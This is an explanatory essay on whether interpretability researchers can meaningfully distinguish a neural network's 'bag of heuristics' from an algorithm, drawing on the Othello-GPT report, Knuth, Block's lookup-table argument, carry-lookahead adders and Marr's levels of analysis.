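# Is there a well-defined difference between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm in a neural network?

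## What is claimed when a network is said to use heuristics and not an algorithm

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between those units, and no programmer writes down the procedure that results. Interpretability researchers try to work out that procedure by studying the trained network. Sometimes they find a method that a mathematician would recognise. In other cases they find many small rules, each tied to a narrow pattern in the input, whose effects add up to the answer. They call such a collection a "bag of heuristics" and usually contrast it with an "algorithm". Depending on what the two words mean, the contrast could be between two kinds of machinery or between two ways of describing the same machinery.

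### The Othello report

In July 2024 a group of researchers published an interim report on Othello-GPT, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with eight layers and 25 million parameters. The network takes the list of moves so far in a game of Othello and scores each square as the next move. It learned from games of random legal moves, so the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the legal squares. A move is legal if it goes on an empty square from which a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces runs up to one of the player's own.

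Earlier work had shown that the network represents the board. A linear classifier could tell from the network's activity whether each square was empty, held a piece belonging to the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. When researchers edited the activity to change the classifier's output, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The 2024 group wanted to know how the network computes the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board.

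For the step from board to legal moves, they found neurons that each respond to a few line-ups of pieces. They counted 1,036 line-ups that make a move legal in Othello, between 15 and 18 for each square. They tested neurons as yes-or-no detectors on 60,000 board positions and found 610 that picked out a group of line-ups almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. The detectors of this quality in layers four to six that each serve a single square covered 75.2% of all line-ups.

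The evidence on how the network works out the board was thinner. The group's main example was a rule that shifts the reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 has been played and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the mover, and the network then doesn't reach the right reading until a later layer. From all this, the group guessed that Othello-GPT runs on many independent heuristics, which they contrasted with a "crisp algorithm with a short description length", but they said they could not rule out a succinct algorithm working alongside the rules.

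### Terms for the parts of a network

In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer. Its activation is a single number that varies with the input. A typical pattern neuron in Othello-GPT has a high activation when one of a few line-ups of discs makes a particular square, say G1, a legal move, and a low activation otherwise.

A circuit is the part of a network that performs one task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), the study of language models that popularized the phrase "bag of heuristics", requires a circuit to be a minimal set of connected components. The Othello group traced one such circuit, which determines whether a square is empty, and observed it operating in a test set of 50 games. They did not check whether the network also determines this in some other way.

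A basis is the set of directions in which one describes a layer's activity. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 5 and 1 on some input. One can record that state as the pair (5, 1) or as the sum 6 and the difference 4, and either record can be computed from the other. The choice of basis can still affect what one finds. If the first neuron holds *x* + *y* and the second holds *x* − *y*, then each neuron mixes two quantities, while their sum, 2*x*, depends only on *x*. The classifiers that read the Othello board use combinations of many coordinates, whereas the search for pattern neurons looked at coordinates one at a time.

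Ablation means switching a component off, or fixing it at its average, to see what the network can no longer do. Nikankin and colleagues use the average over all their arithmetic prompts, so the component keeps a typical value but carries no information about the particular sum. The Othello group ablated pattern neurons on games that contained the matching line-ups. In layers three to six, this changed the probability of the matching square by −1.5% on average, against 0.03% for the other squares. In the last layer, it raised the probability of the matching square by 15%, so those neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps to even out the final distribution. An effect of 1.5% is about what one would expect if many neurons each contribute a little, or if another mechanism produces most of the result, which is one reason why the group's caution about a second mechanism was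 justified.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Nikankin and colleagues run a model on "21 + 17 =" and store what each component does. They then run it on "226 − 68 =", overwrite one component with its stored value, and watch whether the model's answer moves from 158 towards 38. Writing *r* for the right answer, *r′* for the answer to the other prompt, and P and P\* for probabilities before and after the swap, they score the component by

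$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

If the swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the two ratios are 3 and 2, and the score is 1.5. A high score shows that the component affects the answer, but not what the component computes.

### What the two words meant before

Donald Knuth gives the usual conditions for an algorithm in the opening section of *The Art of Computer Programming*. An algorithm must stop after finitely many steps, and each step must be precise. It has zero or more inputs, and one or more outputs that have a specified relation to the inputs. Its operations must be basic enough for a person to carry out exactly with pencil and paper. His example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which divides one number by the other, keeps the divisor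 and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Starting from 544 and 119, it gives 119 and 68, then 68 and 51, then 51 and 17. Since 17 divides 51 exactly, the answer is 17.

These conditions don't require an algorithm to be short, and they allow a procedure made of many narrow rules. Knuth mentions simplicity and elegance only as marks of a *good* algorithm. He makes the idea of a basic operation precise with a numbered list of rewriting rules, taken from the mathematician A. A. Markov. Each rule specifies a string of letters. If the string occurs in the current text, the rule replaces it and passes control to one rule on the list, and if not, to another. Knuth remarks that such pattern-matching rules are enough for anything that people can do by hand. Markov's rules run in a definite order, unlike the heuristics in a bag, but "evaluate every rule, add up the effects, take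 the highest score" is also a precise procedure that terminates.

Othello-GPT therefore passes nearly the whole test. It goes through eight layers and halts, and each step is definite arithmetic. Knuth's exclusion of operations on arbitrary real numbers with infinite decimal expansions does not apply, because a computer stores a network's weights to finitely many digits. Only the clause about the output is debatable. Earlier work found that the network's top choice was an illegal move in about 0.01% of cases. If the specified relation is "a legal move in this position", the network is not an algorithm for that problem, though it is still an algorithm for whatever function it does compute.

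Researchers have contrasted heuristics with algorithms since the early years of artificial intelligence. In the 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed a program that searched for proofs of theorems in elementary symbolic logic. The RAND report that specified it, *The Logic Theory Machine*, distinguished its methods from the "systematic algorithms" of ordinary computing and likened them to the way people solve problems. They then ran the program on a computer to gather data on problem-solving, and *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) described the results as a case study in heuristic. In most later definitions, a heuristic is still a method without a guarantee of success, a shortcut that tends to give good results and sometimes fails. For example, "start in the centre square" is a heuristic for noughts and crosses, although other procedures for the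 game guarantee at least a draw.

But the proof-finding program was itself software, which *The Logic Theory Machine* lays out in a formal pseudo-code suitable for a digital computer. With a limit on its running time, the program meets all of Knuth's conditions, though it is not guaranteed to find a proof when one exists. Heuristics can also be part of a procedure that does come with a guarantee. A route-finding program may use a rough estimate of the remaining distance to choose which road to explore next, and it can still guarantee the shortest route if the estimate never exceeds the true distance.

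Every heuristic program that halts is an algorithm under the older definitions, so "this network uses heuristics and not an algorithm" would be false of any network that runs on a computer. People who write such sentences must mean something narrower. Romanycia and Pelletier (1985), in *What is a heuristic?*, found similar confusion in the artificial intelligence research of their day. Researchers applied the word "heuristic" to rather different aspects of their programs and disagreed about what counted as one. Romanycia and Pelletier explained this by saying that a typical heuristic has several features at once, and that each researcher had picked a different one as essential.

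### Four contrasts under one phrase

In interpretability, saying that a network uses a bag of heuristics and not an algorithm can express at least four contrasts. These are between a procedure that guarantees the right answer and one that can fail, between a single procedure and many independent parts, between a short description and a long one, and between validity for all inputs and validity only for familiar ones. People often speak as if an algorithm had the first property in each pair and a bag of heuristics had the second.

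Testing whether a whole number from 2 to 999 is prime illustrates the difference between using heuristics and using an algorithm. One method answers "prime" for every odd number and "not prime" for every even one, which is right for 665 of the 998 numbers. A second stores all 998 answers in a list. A third uses eleven detectors, one for each prime from 2 to 31, and answers "prime" when none of them responds. The detector for 7, for example, responds to any multiple of 7 larger than 7 itself. A fourth method, trial division, tries dividing the number by every prime up to its square root.

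| Procedure | Right from 2 to 999? | Parts | Length as written | Above 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Odd numbers are prime" | No, wrong for a third | One rule | Very short | Errs more and more often |
| Written list | Yes | 998 entries | Long | Gives no answer |
| Eleven detectors | Yes | Eleven, in no order | Short | Right up to 1,368, then errs |
| Trial division | Yes | One loop | Short | Right |

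The rule about odd numbers is short and unified but often wrong, while the list is long and has no unity but is always right within its range. The detectors are harder to classify. They are narrow pattern-matchers that work independently and in no order, which fits the usual picture of a bag of heuristics, yet they are exact on every number in the range and can be described in one sentence. They first fail at 1,369, which is 37 times 37.

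Measuring length as written raises a further difficulty, because a short program could print the long list. Anyone who uses brevity as the test therefore has to say whether they are measuring the list or the program. A telephone directory is long by either measure, since no short rule generates its entries, but it can still be correct throughout.

Studies that report heuristics and not an algorithm rely on different contrasts between the two. The Othello report appeals to the independence of the rules and to description length, and adds that Othello-GPT makes errors that a simple logical program would not. Validity for unfamiliar inputs plays little part there. It is close to the centre for Nikankin and colleagues, who ask whether language models learn robust, generalisable algorithms or memorise their training data. They conclude that the models do neither, and instead use an unordered combination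 of simple rules. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) emphasises length. It concedes that a network's sequence of matrices could already be called an algorithm, but says this clashes with the intuitive notion that an algorithm gives a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. The paper makes "succinct" precise with a function *f*. A program P admits an *f*-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm whose size is at most *f* of the size of P. If *f* is the square root, a network that takes a million symbols to write down needs an algorithm of at most a thousand symbols. This makes brevity, which Knuth considered a merit in an algorithm, part of the definition. "Intelligible" is harder to quantify, because it depends on the reader.

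Othello-GPT's architecture limited the kinds of procedure it could learn. The obvious way to follow a game is to update the board after each move, which can take 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A programmer would write the legality check once and loop it over the squares, but a network that handles all the squares in the same pass needs some copy of the check for each one. Separate detectors for separate squares are therefore evidence against a step-by-step program, which the network had too few layers to run, but much weaker evidence against a single rule applied to many squares at once. The rule for B4 and C4, which is sometimes false, is better evidence that the network uses heuristics, because an exact legality check copied across the board would not need it.

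Anyone can test some of these properties from outside the network. Once the task and the range of inputs are fixed, there is a fact about whether the network ever picks an illegal move and whether it keeps working on unusual games. But such tests reveal little about what happens inside. For example, the list, the detectors and trial division agree on every number below 1,000. The number of parts and the length of the description do concern the inside, but to measure them a researcher must first choose the basis in which to look for parts, the language in which to write the description, or how finely to divide the computation. This last choice leads to what the neuroscientist David Marr called levels of analysis. The question is whether any of the four contrasts, or some combination of them, picks out a fact about the network that would still hold if another researcher chose differently.

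## The argument that any finite algorithm can be written as a table

A researcher can always describe a neural network's single pass from input to output either as a series of steps or as a list of cases. This is the simplest argument against treating "heuristics" and "algorithm" as names for two kinds of computation.

In one pass, a network receives one of finitely many inputs. Othello-GPT receives a list of moves, and since players can fill each of the 60 open squares only once, there are at most about 2 × 10^82 such lists. A language model also has finitely many possible inputs, because it accepts a limited number of words or word-pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Any function on finitely many inputs has a lookup table, which pairs each input with its output, and anyone can group the rows of that table and call the result a list of cases. "The network's behaviour is a list of cases" is therefore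 true of every network, including one that runs Euclid's method perfectly, so it cannot distinguish one kind of network from another.

Being able to write any finite algorithm as a table does not mean that every network works by looking up answers. People who call a network "just a lookup table" usually mean that it stores answers and retrieves them, which could be true of one network and false of another with the same outputs. But they need to say which procedures retrieve an answer and which work it out, which is hard even for simple addition.

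### Four ways to add two numbers below 100

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a table of their sums has 10,000 rows. One row pairs 36 and 47 with 83.

A case split can do the same job with 500 rules. A hundred of them use only the last digits. For 36 + 47, the last digits are 6 and 7, so the sum ends in 3. The other 400 use only approximate size. They place each number in a block of five, here 35–39 and 45–49, and give a range for the sum, here 80–88. Each rule adds a point to every answer it allows, and only 83 gets a point from both the last-digit rule and the size rule. The method never fails because the range always covers nine consecutive numbers, no two of which share a last digit.

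The school method uses a table of 100 digit sums and a rule for carrying. To add 36 and 47, it looks up 6 + 7, writes 3 and carries 1, then looks up 3 + 4 and adds the carried 1. Counting uses only a rule for moving to the next number, applied 47 times starting from 36.

| Procedure | What it stores | Work for 36 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 10,000 sums | One lookup |
| Last digit and size | 500 rules | Two rules match |
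| Digit table with carrying | 100 sums and a carry rule | Three lookups |
| Counting | How to find the next number | 47 steps |

Most people would call counting and the school method algorithms, and the full table a list of memorised answers. The case split, like the eleven prime detectors, is a set of narrow rules in no order that together always give the right answer. With blocks ten wide, it would no longer be exact, because 36 and 47 would give a range from 70 to 88, which contains two numbers ending in 3, 73 and 83. Making the size rules coarser can therefore remove the guarantee of a right answer without changing the general form of the collection.

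### Turning a loop into a table

A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a machine, can rewrite the program without changing its output. Two standard rewritings are enough to turn counting into the full table. The counting program is a loop:

```
while b > 0:
    a = a + 1
    b = b - 1
return a
```

Loop unrolling replaces a loop with copies of its contents. Since *b* is never above 99, the compiler can write "if *b* is above 0, add 1 to *a* and take 1 from *b*" ninety-nine times and drop the loop. Partial evaluation then does in advance any work whose inputs are already known. The compiler makes a separate branch for each value of *b*. In the branch for 47, the first 47 tests will succeed and the rest will fail, so the branch shrinks to "add 47 to *a*". If the compiler also branches on *a*, nothing remains to compute. The branch for *a* = 36 and *b* = 47 just returns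 83, and the program has become a table with 10,000 rows.

The same rewritings also connect the other forms. Suppose a program adds column by column, counting to add each pair of digits. If the compiler does the counting in advance for all 100 pairs, it gets the digit table. If it then branches on the last digits of the two numbers, it can finish the units column in each branch and leave only the tens. The 100 final digits are the last-digit rules of the case split, which uses its 400 size rules in place of the carry. Branching on the remaining digits gives the full table again.

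It is hard to say at which step the algorithm disappears. Taking out the loop doesn't eliminate it, because a child who adds the units and then the tens follows a fixed pair of steps and is still adding. Using stored answers doesn't eliminate it either, since the school method already relies on a hundred stored single-digit sums. Any limit on the number of stored answers would be arbitrary.

The two ends of a series can differ even if there is no sharp break between them, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Here the ends differ in how many sums depend on one stored item. Changing the full table's entry for 36 + 47 makes only that sum wrong, while changing the digit table's entry for 6 + 7 from 13 to 14 makes 199 sums wrong. These are the hundred pairs with 6 and 7 in the units and the hundred with 6 and 7 in the tens, less one because 66 + 77 belongs to both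 groups. The compiler preserves the intact program's outputs but not this pattern of dependence, so the procedures themselves differ, not just their descriptions. The case split again falls in the middle, with a hundred sums depending on each last-digit rule.

### Block's machine and McDermott's reply

Philosophers have had a version of this dispute about intelligence. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can always give sensible replies in conversation. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's side makes sense. After each remark from the person, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. In a variant, the programmers write a tree with one chosen reply to every possible remark, which avoids storing the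 same openings repeatedly.

Block said that this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the cleverness in its replies would be that of its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. If he is right, two systems with the same outputs can differ in a way that matters, and saying that one of them uses a table can be a substantive claim. But he said little about what the machine lacks. He called it a "richness" of information processing, suggested that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and said he wished he could say more. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects the argument because he thinks the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, counts against its intelligence.

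McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, used program transformation to reply to Block. He supposes that someone has written an accurate computational model of a person, whom he calls Aunt Bertha. The model runs in a loop that reads a remark, computes a reply from a store of beliefs and updates the store. The conversation lasts an hour, so the loop can run only a limited number of times.

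A compiler with unlimited space could unfold the first round of the loop and make a branch for every remark the other person might type. McDermott limits the length and vocabulary of a remark and still estimates about 10^367 possible remarks. Within a branch the remark is known, so the compiler can work out the reply and the updated beliefs in advance. If the program uses random numbers, the compiler can draw those in advance too. It then unfolds the next round inside every branch, and continues until the branches cover the full hour of conversation. Finally, it flattens the nested branches into one long list of tests, each of which checks the whole conversation so far and gives the next reply. This list is Block's table, and the compiler can produce it without a programmer having to think of any of the replies.

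McDermott asks when a program stops being intelligent as it is rewritten step by step into a table, and finds no plausible point. In his view the table is an optimised version of the original program, just as intelligent but with a shorter life. This undermines the inference from "it is a table" to "nothing clever produced these answers", but is less convincing as an argument that the original procedure survives in the table. In his own example, the original program stores in one place the belief that Bertha's husband is called Herb, and consults it whenever the name comes up. The table has no store of beliefs, and the name appears in a huge number of separate replies. Renaming the husband would mean changing one record in the original program, but every one of those replies in the table. McDermott shows that no single rewriting destroys the program's intelligence, but not that the rewritings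 preserve its organisation.

### Whether size restores the distinction

One objection is that most of these tables could never exist. Block estimated that an hour's conversation would need about 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. His reply doesn't apply to neural networks, which are physical devices with a fixed number of weights and can't use a table too large to fit in them.

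Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, works through this objection for addition. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has a chapter for every possible first number, each chapter has a section for every possible second number, and so on through all twenty numbers, with the sum printed at the last level. Following the book is plainly not adding. But the book needs 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. Storing only some of the entries doesn't help, because a book with 10^20 of them would have a one in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

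Book B gives the same sums and is "more like a pamphlet". It has a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and four short procedures for looking up two digits, adding a digit to a three-digit running total, adding up a column of twenty digits, and carrying from one column to the next. Levesque says that a person who memorised Book B would have learned to add, even if they had never heard of addition. He argues that once a table is too large to store, the only way to get the sums right is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. Any procedure that does this for any list of numbers, he says, deserves to be called addition. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) reports a similar result for Block's machine, which uses memorised answers. Shieber calculates from the capacity of space and time to store and transmit information that such a machine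 could pass a Turing test of no more than a few seconds.

The objection doesn't apply to small tasks. The sums of all pairs of numbers below 100 fit on a few sheets of paper. Numbers below 1,000 give a million pairs, and at 11 bits per sum the table takes up about 1.4 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of a large language model's weights. Levesque accepts that size doesn't rule out every such table. A device that held the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need 10^20 entries, which he thought was at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. He says that a person who simply consulted it would not know how to add.

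But Levesque also describes a Book C, in which the person uses the same device repeatedly to add up twenty numbers, and he says this person *is* adding. His Book D does the same on a smaller scale, using a 100 × 100 table to handle the columns two digits at a time, which amounts to ordinary addition in base 100. That table contains every sum of two numbers below 100, so it is a substitute for addition when the task is to add two such numbers, but a basic step of addition when the numbers are longer. Levesque cares whether someone could easily adapt the procedure to more and longer numbers. That question goes beyond the finite set of inputs from which the table argument starts, and for a network with a fixed input size it may be a question about some other, larger network.

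Size also doesn't help with functions that have no pattern. Katz (2011) states in *Notes on Complexity Theory* that some yes-or-no functions of *n* bits require circuits of nearly 2^*n*/*n* gates, where a gate is a unit that does one simple logical operation. For 30 bits, that is about 36 million gates, compared with about a billion rows in a table. No circuit for such a function can be short in the way that Book B is, so a network that computed it exactly would be enormous whatever method it used.

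Othello is a large task with plenty of structure, so the objection applies to it. A network with 25 million parameters cannot hold a table of 10^82 move lists, or even one of the about 3 × 10^30 ways to fill a board. But this rules out only the complete table, and nobody had proposed that Othello-GPT used one. A network that checks lines of pieces on separate parts of the board also breaks up its input and combines the results. Levesque could conclude that his room was adding if it didn't use a table, because the room must give the right sum every time. Othello-GPT sometimes picks an illegal move, so it could be using many rules that are usually right. We can infer from its size that it compresses the task somehow, but not whether it uses an algorithm in the narrower sense or a bag of heuristics.

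### An adder made of unordered checks

A carry-lookahead adder, a circuit that adds binary numbers (written in 0s and 1s), looks like a bag of narrow rules and is exact. The usual method of addition works from right to left, because each position needs the carry from the one before, so longer numbers take more steps. A carry-lookahead adder finds all the carries at once.

Let *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ be the bits of the two numbers at position *i*, counting from 0 on the right. A position generates a carry if both of its bits are 1, and passes on a carry that reaches it if exactly one of them is 1. In symbols, *G*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ ∧ *B*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ ⊕ *B*ᵢ, where ∧ means "and" and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". *Addition Limits*, a set of lecture notes on fast adders, writes out the first few carries. With ∨ for "or", and no carry coming in from outside, they are

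$$C_1 = G_0$$
$$C_2 = G_1 \vee (P_1 \wedge G_0)$$
$$C_3 = G_2 \vee (P_2 \wedge G_1) \vee (P_2 \wedge P_1 \wedge G_0)$$

The general formula is

$$C_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\left(G_j \wedge \bigwedge_{k=j+1}^{i-1} P_k\right)$$

This means position *i* receives a carry if some lower position *j* generates one and every position in between passes it on. The sum's bit at position *i* is then *A*ᵢ ⊕ *B*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ.

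Numbers below 100 fit into seven bits, for which the formula gives 28 checks. Each tests a run of neighbouring positions for one pattern. In binary, 36 is 0100100 and 47 is 0101111. Adding them generates carries at positions 2 and 5, and positions 0, 1 and 3 would pass on any carry they received. Three of the 28 checks succeed, one for each of the carries from position 2 to 3, from position 2 through 3 to 4, and from position 5 to 6. The resulting bits are 1010011, which is 83.

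None of the checks depends on another, so they can all run at once. If a gate can take any number of inputs, the adder needs the same small number of layers however long the numbers are, which is why theorists call it a constant-depth circuit. Real gates take only a few inputs, so the depth of a physical adder grows slowly with the length of the numbers. A separate neuron could do each check by responding only when all the required signals are present. A researcher who studied these neurons one at a time would find 28 narrow pattern detectors and might not notice that one line of algebra generates them all.

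Complexity theorists describe this kind of generating rule with the concept of uniformity. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a circuit for adding seven-bit numbers can't add eight-bit ones, and solving a problem at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each size. If the circuits in a family can be unrelated, the family can solve problems that no program can. For example, suppose that the correct answer depends only on the length of the input. Each circuit can then have the answer for its own length built in, even if no program could work those answers out. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring the family to be uniform, which means that a single program, given the size, can write out the circuit. *Circuit complexity* (2019), a set of Oxford lecture slides, allows that program very little memory, and states that uniform circuits whose size is bounded by some fixed power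 of the input's length can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps bounded in the same way. The lookahead adder is uniform, because the formula for *C*ᵢ produces the circuit for any number of bits.

Uniformity is a property of circuit families, and a trained network is a single circuit of one size. This rules out what would otherwise be an attractive definition of "algorithm" for a parallel device, because any single circuit belongs to some uniform family. A program can store that circuit whole and write out trivial ones for all other sizes. A researcher can instead ask whether a single network's checks follow from a rule much shorter than the list of checks, which is a question about description length.

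### The comments on the Othello report

A comment on the online report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) brought the adder into the debate about heuristics. The commenter observed that the adder's individual neurons would be simple logical operations with "no algorithm in sight". The same is true of an ordinary program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops. Once compiled, it runs as a long series of local checks, and without the source code, only their order still reflects the algorithm. On a parallel device, that order is lost too. The commenter concluded that if a short description can generate the rules in Othello-GPT, they may be a crisp algorithm in parallel form, and wondered whether training tends to favour such solutions.

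A short rule generates the line-ups that make a move legal. For each square, each of the eight directions and each length that fits on the board, there is one line-up, a run of the opponent's pieces that ends in one of the player's own. This gives 168 line-ups for each of the four horizontal and vertical directions and 91 for each of the four diagonal ones, or 1,036 in all, which matches the Othello group's count. But this rule describes Othello and would hold whatever the network did. The group's 610 pattern neurons each respond to some collection of line-ups. A short rule also generates the neurons if these collections follow the same plan on every square, but if they differ haphazardly, a full description has to list them one by one. The report did not compare the collections across squares.

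Another commenter doubted that a transformer of this size could do anything more "algorithmic". When Othello-GPT works on the latest move, each layer can draw only on what earlier layers computed for previous moves. Suppose the network finishes working out the board in layer six. The finished boards for earlier moves are then available only after layer six, which is too late to help with the current board. This rules out a single component that determines which pieces each move flips, because it would need the current owner of each piece, which depends on its own results for all the earlier moves. The network therefore has to work from incomplete information about earlier boards, and the commenter suggested that this information would naturally take the form of rules that are probably right. For legal moves, the commenter saw no clear saving in a rule about relative positions, since the network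 would still have to repeat it across the board.

The network's limited depth doesn't prove that it needs rules that are sometimes false. Carrying also looks like it must be done one step at a time, but the lookahead formula does it exactly in a fixed number of layers. A similar formula might exist for Othello's flips. The commenter tried to think of systematic calculations one could program into the network by hand and didn't come up with much, but admitted to not having thought very hard about it.

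*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on interpretability, proposes the bag of heuristics as a useful model of neural network computation as a whole. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data, such as a logical operation or a lookup. By that definition, a network that learned the lookahead adder would also be a bag of heuristics. The phrase may then help researchers decide what to look for, but it no longer contrasts with "algorithm".

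A commenter on the Othello report asked what would happen if a transformer received the board as an 8 × 8 image, with each square as a separate patch. The network would no longer have to reconstruct the board from up to 60 moves, and the person who replied guessed that it would learn an exact algorithm. The same neurons would process every patch, so a legality check that Othello-GPT would need to repeat for each square could appear just once in the weights. A researcher who counted rules by counting neurons would then find one rule in this network and dozens in Othello-GPT, even if both networks applied the same test to every square.

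## Levels of explanation and the size of the parts

Counting neurons is a way of counting physical parts, and two machines that follow the same procedure may need very different numbers of parts. To separate questions about procedures from questions about parts, David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information. The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs, and what procedure turns one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

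His example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, and Marr explained why addition is the right operation by looking at what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Addition meets all of these expectations. At the algorithmic level, the register might represent prices as decimal digits, add the least significant digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* give "wires and transistors" as the implementation level. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure, implemented with a brain and a pencil instead.

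Marr thought that people who started from the parts often went wrong. In his view, most early network models of stereopsis, the perception of depth from two eyes, computed the wrong thing because nobody had first stated the problem precisely. He didn't always divide explanations into three levels. His earlier report *Representing visual information* has two, one for what a system computes and why, and one for how. At another time he counted four, with a level between the transistors and the algorithm for mechanisms such as adders and memories. The levels are a way of sorting questions, and one can sort them more or less finely.

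### Which level the phrase describes

"Bag of heuristics" can describe a network at any of Marr's levels. It can mean that the network computes only a rough version of the intended function, that its procedure applies many rules and adds up their effects, or that its neurons respond to narrow patterns. Each claim needs different evidence. *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain* (Love, 2015) points out that a scientist's choice of level affects even what counts as evidence.

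The Othello group's list of 610 pattern neurons is evidence about the implementation. Drawing a conclusion about the procedure from it requires assuming that separate neurons correspond to separate steps or rules. That assumption can fail, as it does for the carry-lookahead adder, whose 28 checks implement one formula. Tidy, uniform parts are also no evidence of a tidy procedure, because the transistors in a cash register look much the same whether the register adds digits or looks up totals in a stored table.

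In 1986 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a level between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, which he called level 1.5. An explanation at this level identifies the information a system draws on, but not the steps in which it uses that information. For example, an adder that carries from right to left and a lookahead adder follow different steps but draw on the same facts about sums of single bits and about when a carry moves up. A full table of sums for numbers below 100 draws on 10,000 separate facts. At level 1.5, the lookahead adder therefore belongs with the right-to-left adder, although its independent checks make it look more like the table.

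This suggests asking whether Othello-GPT draws on a general fact about lines of pieces or on 1,036 unrelated facts about particular line-ups, which is a better question than whether its neurons are narrow. The answer also depends on the size of the parts. If the network repeats one legality check for each square, a researcher could count the copies as one piece of information because they have the same content, or as 60 because they can fail separately.

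### Simple parts and whole computers

The October 2024 post that proposed the bag of heuristics as a general model of neural networks made the strongest claim of this kind, that a network consists entirely of heuristics. On this view, each layer contains many simple functions whose outputs later layers use. The author thought several decompositions of the same pass through the network could be acceptable, provided that each reproduced the network's behaviour and people could understand it.

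One reader objected that this last condition doesn't follow from the simplicity of the parts. Each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but a computer described gate by gate is almost impossible to follow. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone, so every digital computer consists of simple local rules, whether it is running Euclid's method or printing names from a telephone directory. If "bag of heuristics" means only a system of simple local rules, the phrase applies to everything that runs on a computer, including the usual examples of algorithms.

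The author conceded that a large enough bag of heuristics could account for anything and that the hypothesis might explain too much. Its falsifiable claim was that people could understand the decompositions. The author expected that explaining a single pass would take far fewer rules than a computer has gates.

A neural network can be hard to understand even when its parts are few and simple. Alignment Research Center's *AlgoZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 and failed to understand it fully, although every operation in it is elementary arithmetic and all of its parameters would fit on a single page. This failure doesn't show that nobody could understand the network.

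A further comment on the post suggested limits that would give the hypothesis more content. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five heuristics below it, pass on no more than 30 bits, and make sense without reference to more than four others in its layer. The whole network might have fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. But a NAND gate easily meets most of these limits, since it has two inputs, passes on one bit and makes sense alone. The limit on layers is what rules out an ordinary computer, because a running program depends on very long chains of gates. Limiting the size of the parts therefore does little to narrow the hypothesis unless one also limits how many of them a person has to follow at once.

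The granularity problem is that reports of "many heuristics" or "one algorithm" may reflect how finely the researcher divided the computation. A researcher will always find simple rules by dividing a computation finely enough, and a single operation by leaving it whole.

One example in the discussion below the post is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". In 2024 the linguist Thomas McCoy and colleagues reported tests of how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could decode such ciphers when it wrote out its working. A model that only remembered common ciphers should do best on a shift of 13, which is by far the most common on the internet, while one that moved letters along one place at a time and sometimes slipped should do best on small shifts. GPT-4 showed both patterns,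 with a peak at 13 and generally better results for smaller shifts.

A commenter took the model's advantage on small shifts as evidence of a general but error-prone procedure. The post's author replied that the model might have a set of heuristics that each move a letter by one place, such as *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and a limited ability to combine them. The author accepted that the commenter might call this an algorithm. Having 26 stored steps and a way of repeating them amounts to adding by counting, applied to letters. The two were describing nearly the same mechanism, but the author described its single steps and the commenter the whole chain. Whatever one calls that mechanism, the tests counted against the model relying only on its memory of common ciphers.

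### When two algorithms are the same

We can't say that a network runs one algorithm rather than many without a way to count algorithms. One approach is to group programs so that those in the same group express the same algorithm. Noson Yanofsky developed this idea in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* and later in *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), where each group of programs is an algorithm, and algorithms that compute the same function form a larger group. He listed changes to a program that leave its algorithm the same, but he said that deciding whether two programs are essentially the same is subjective.

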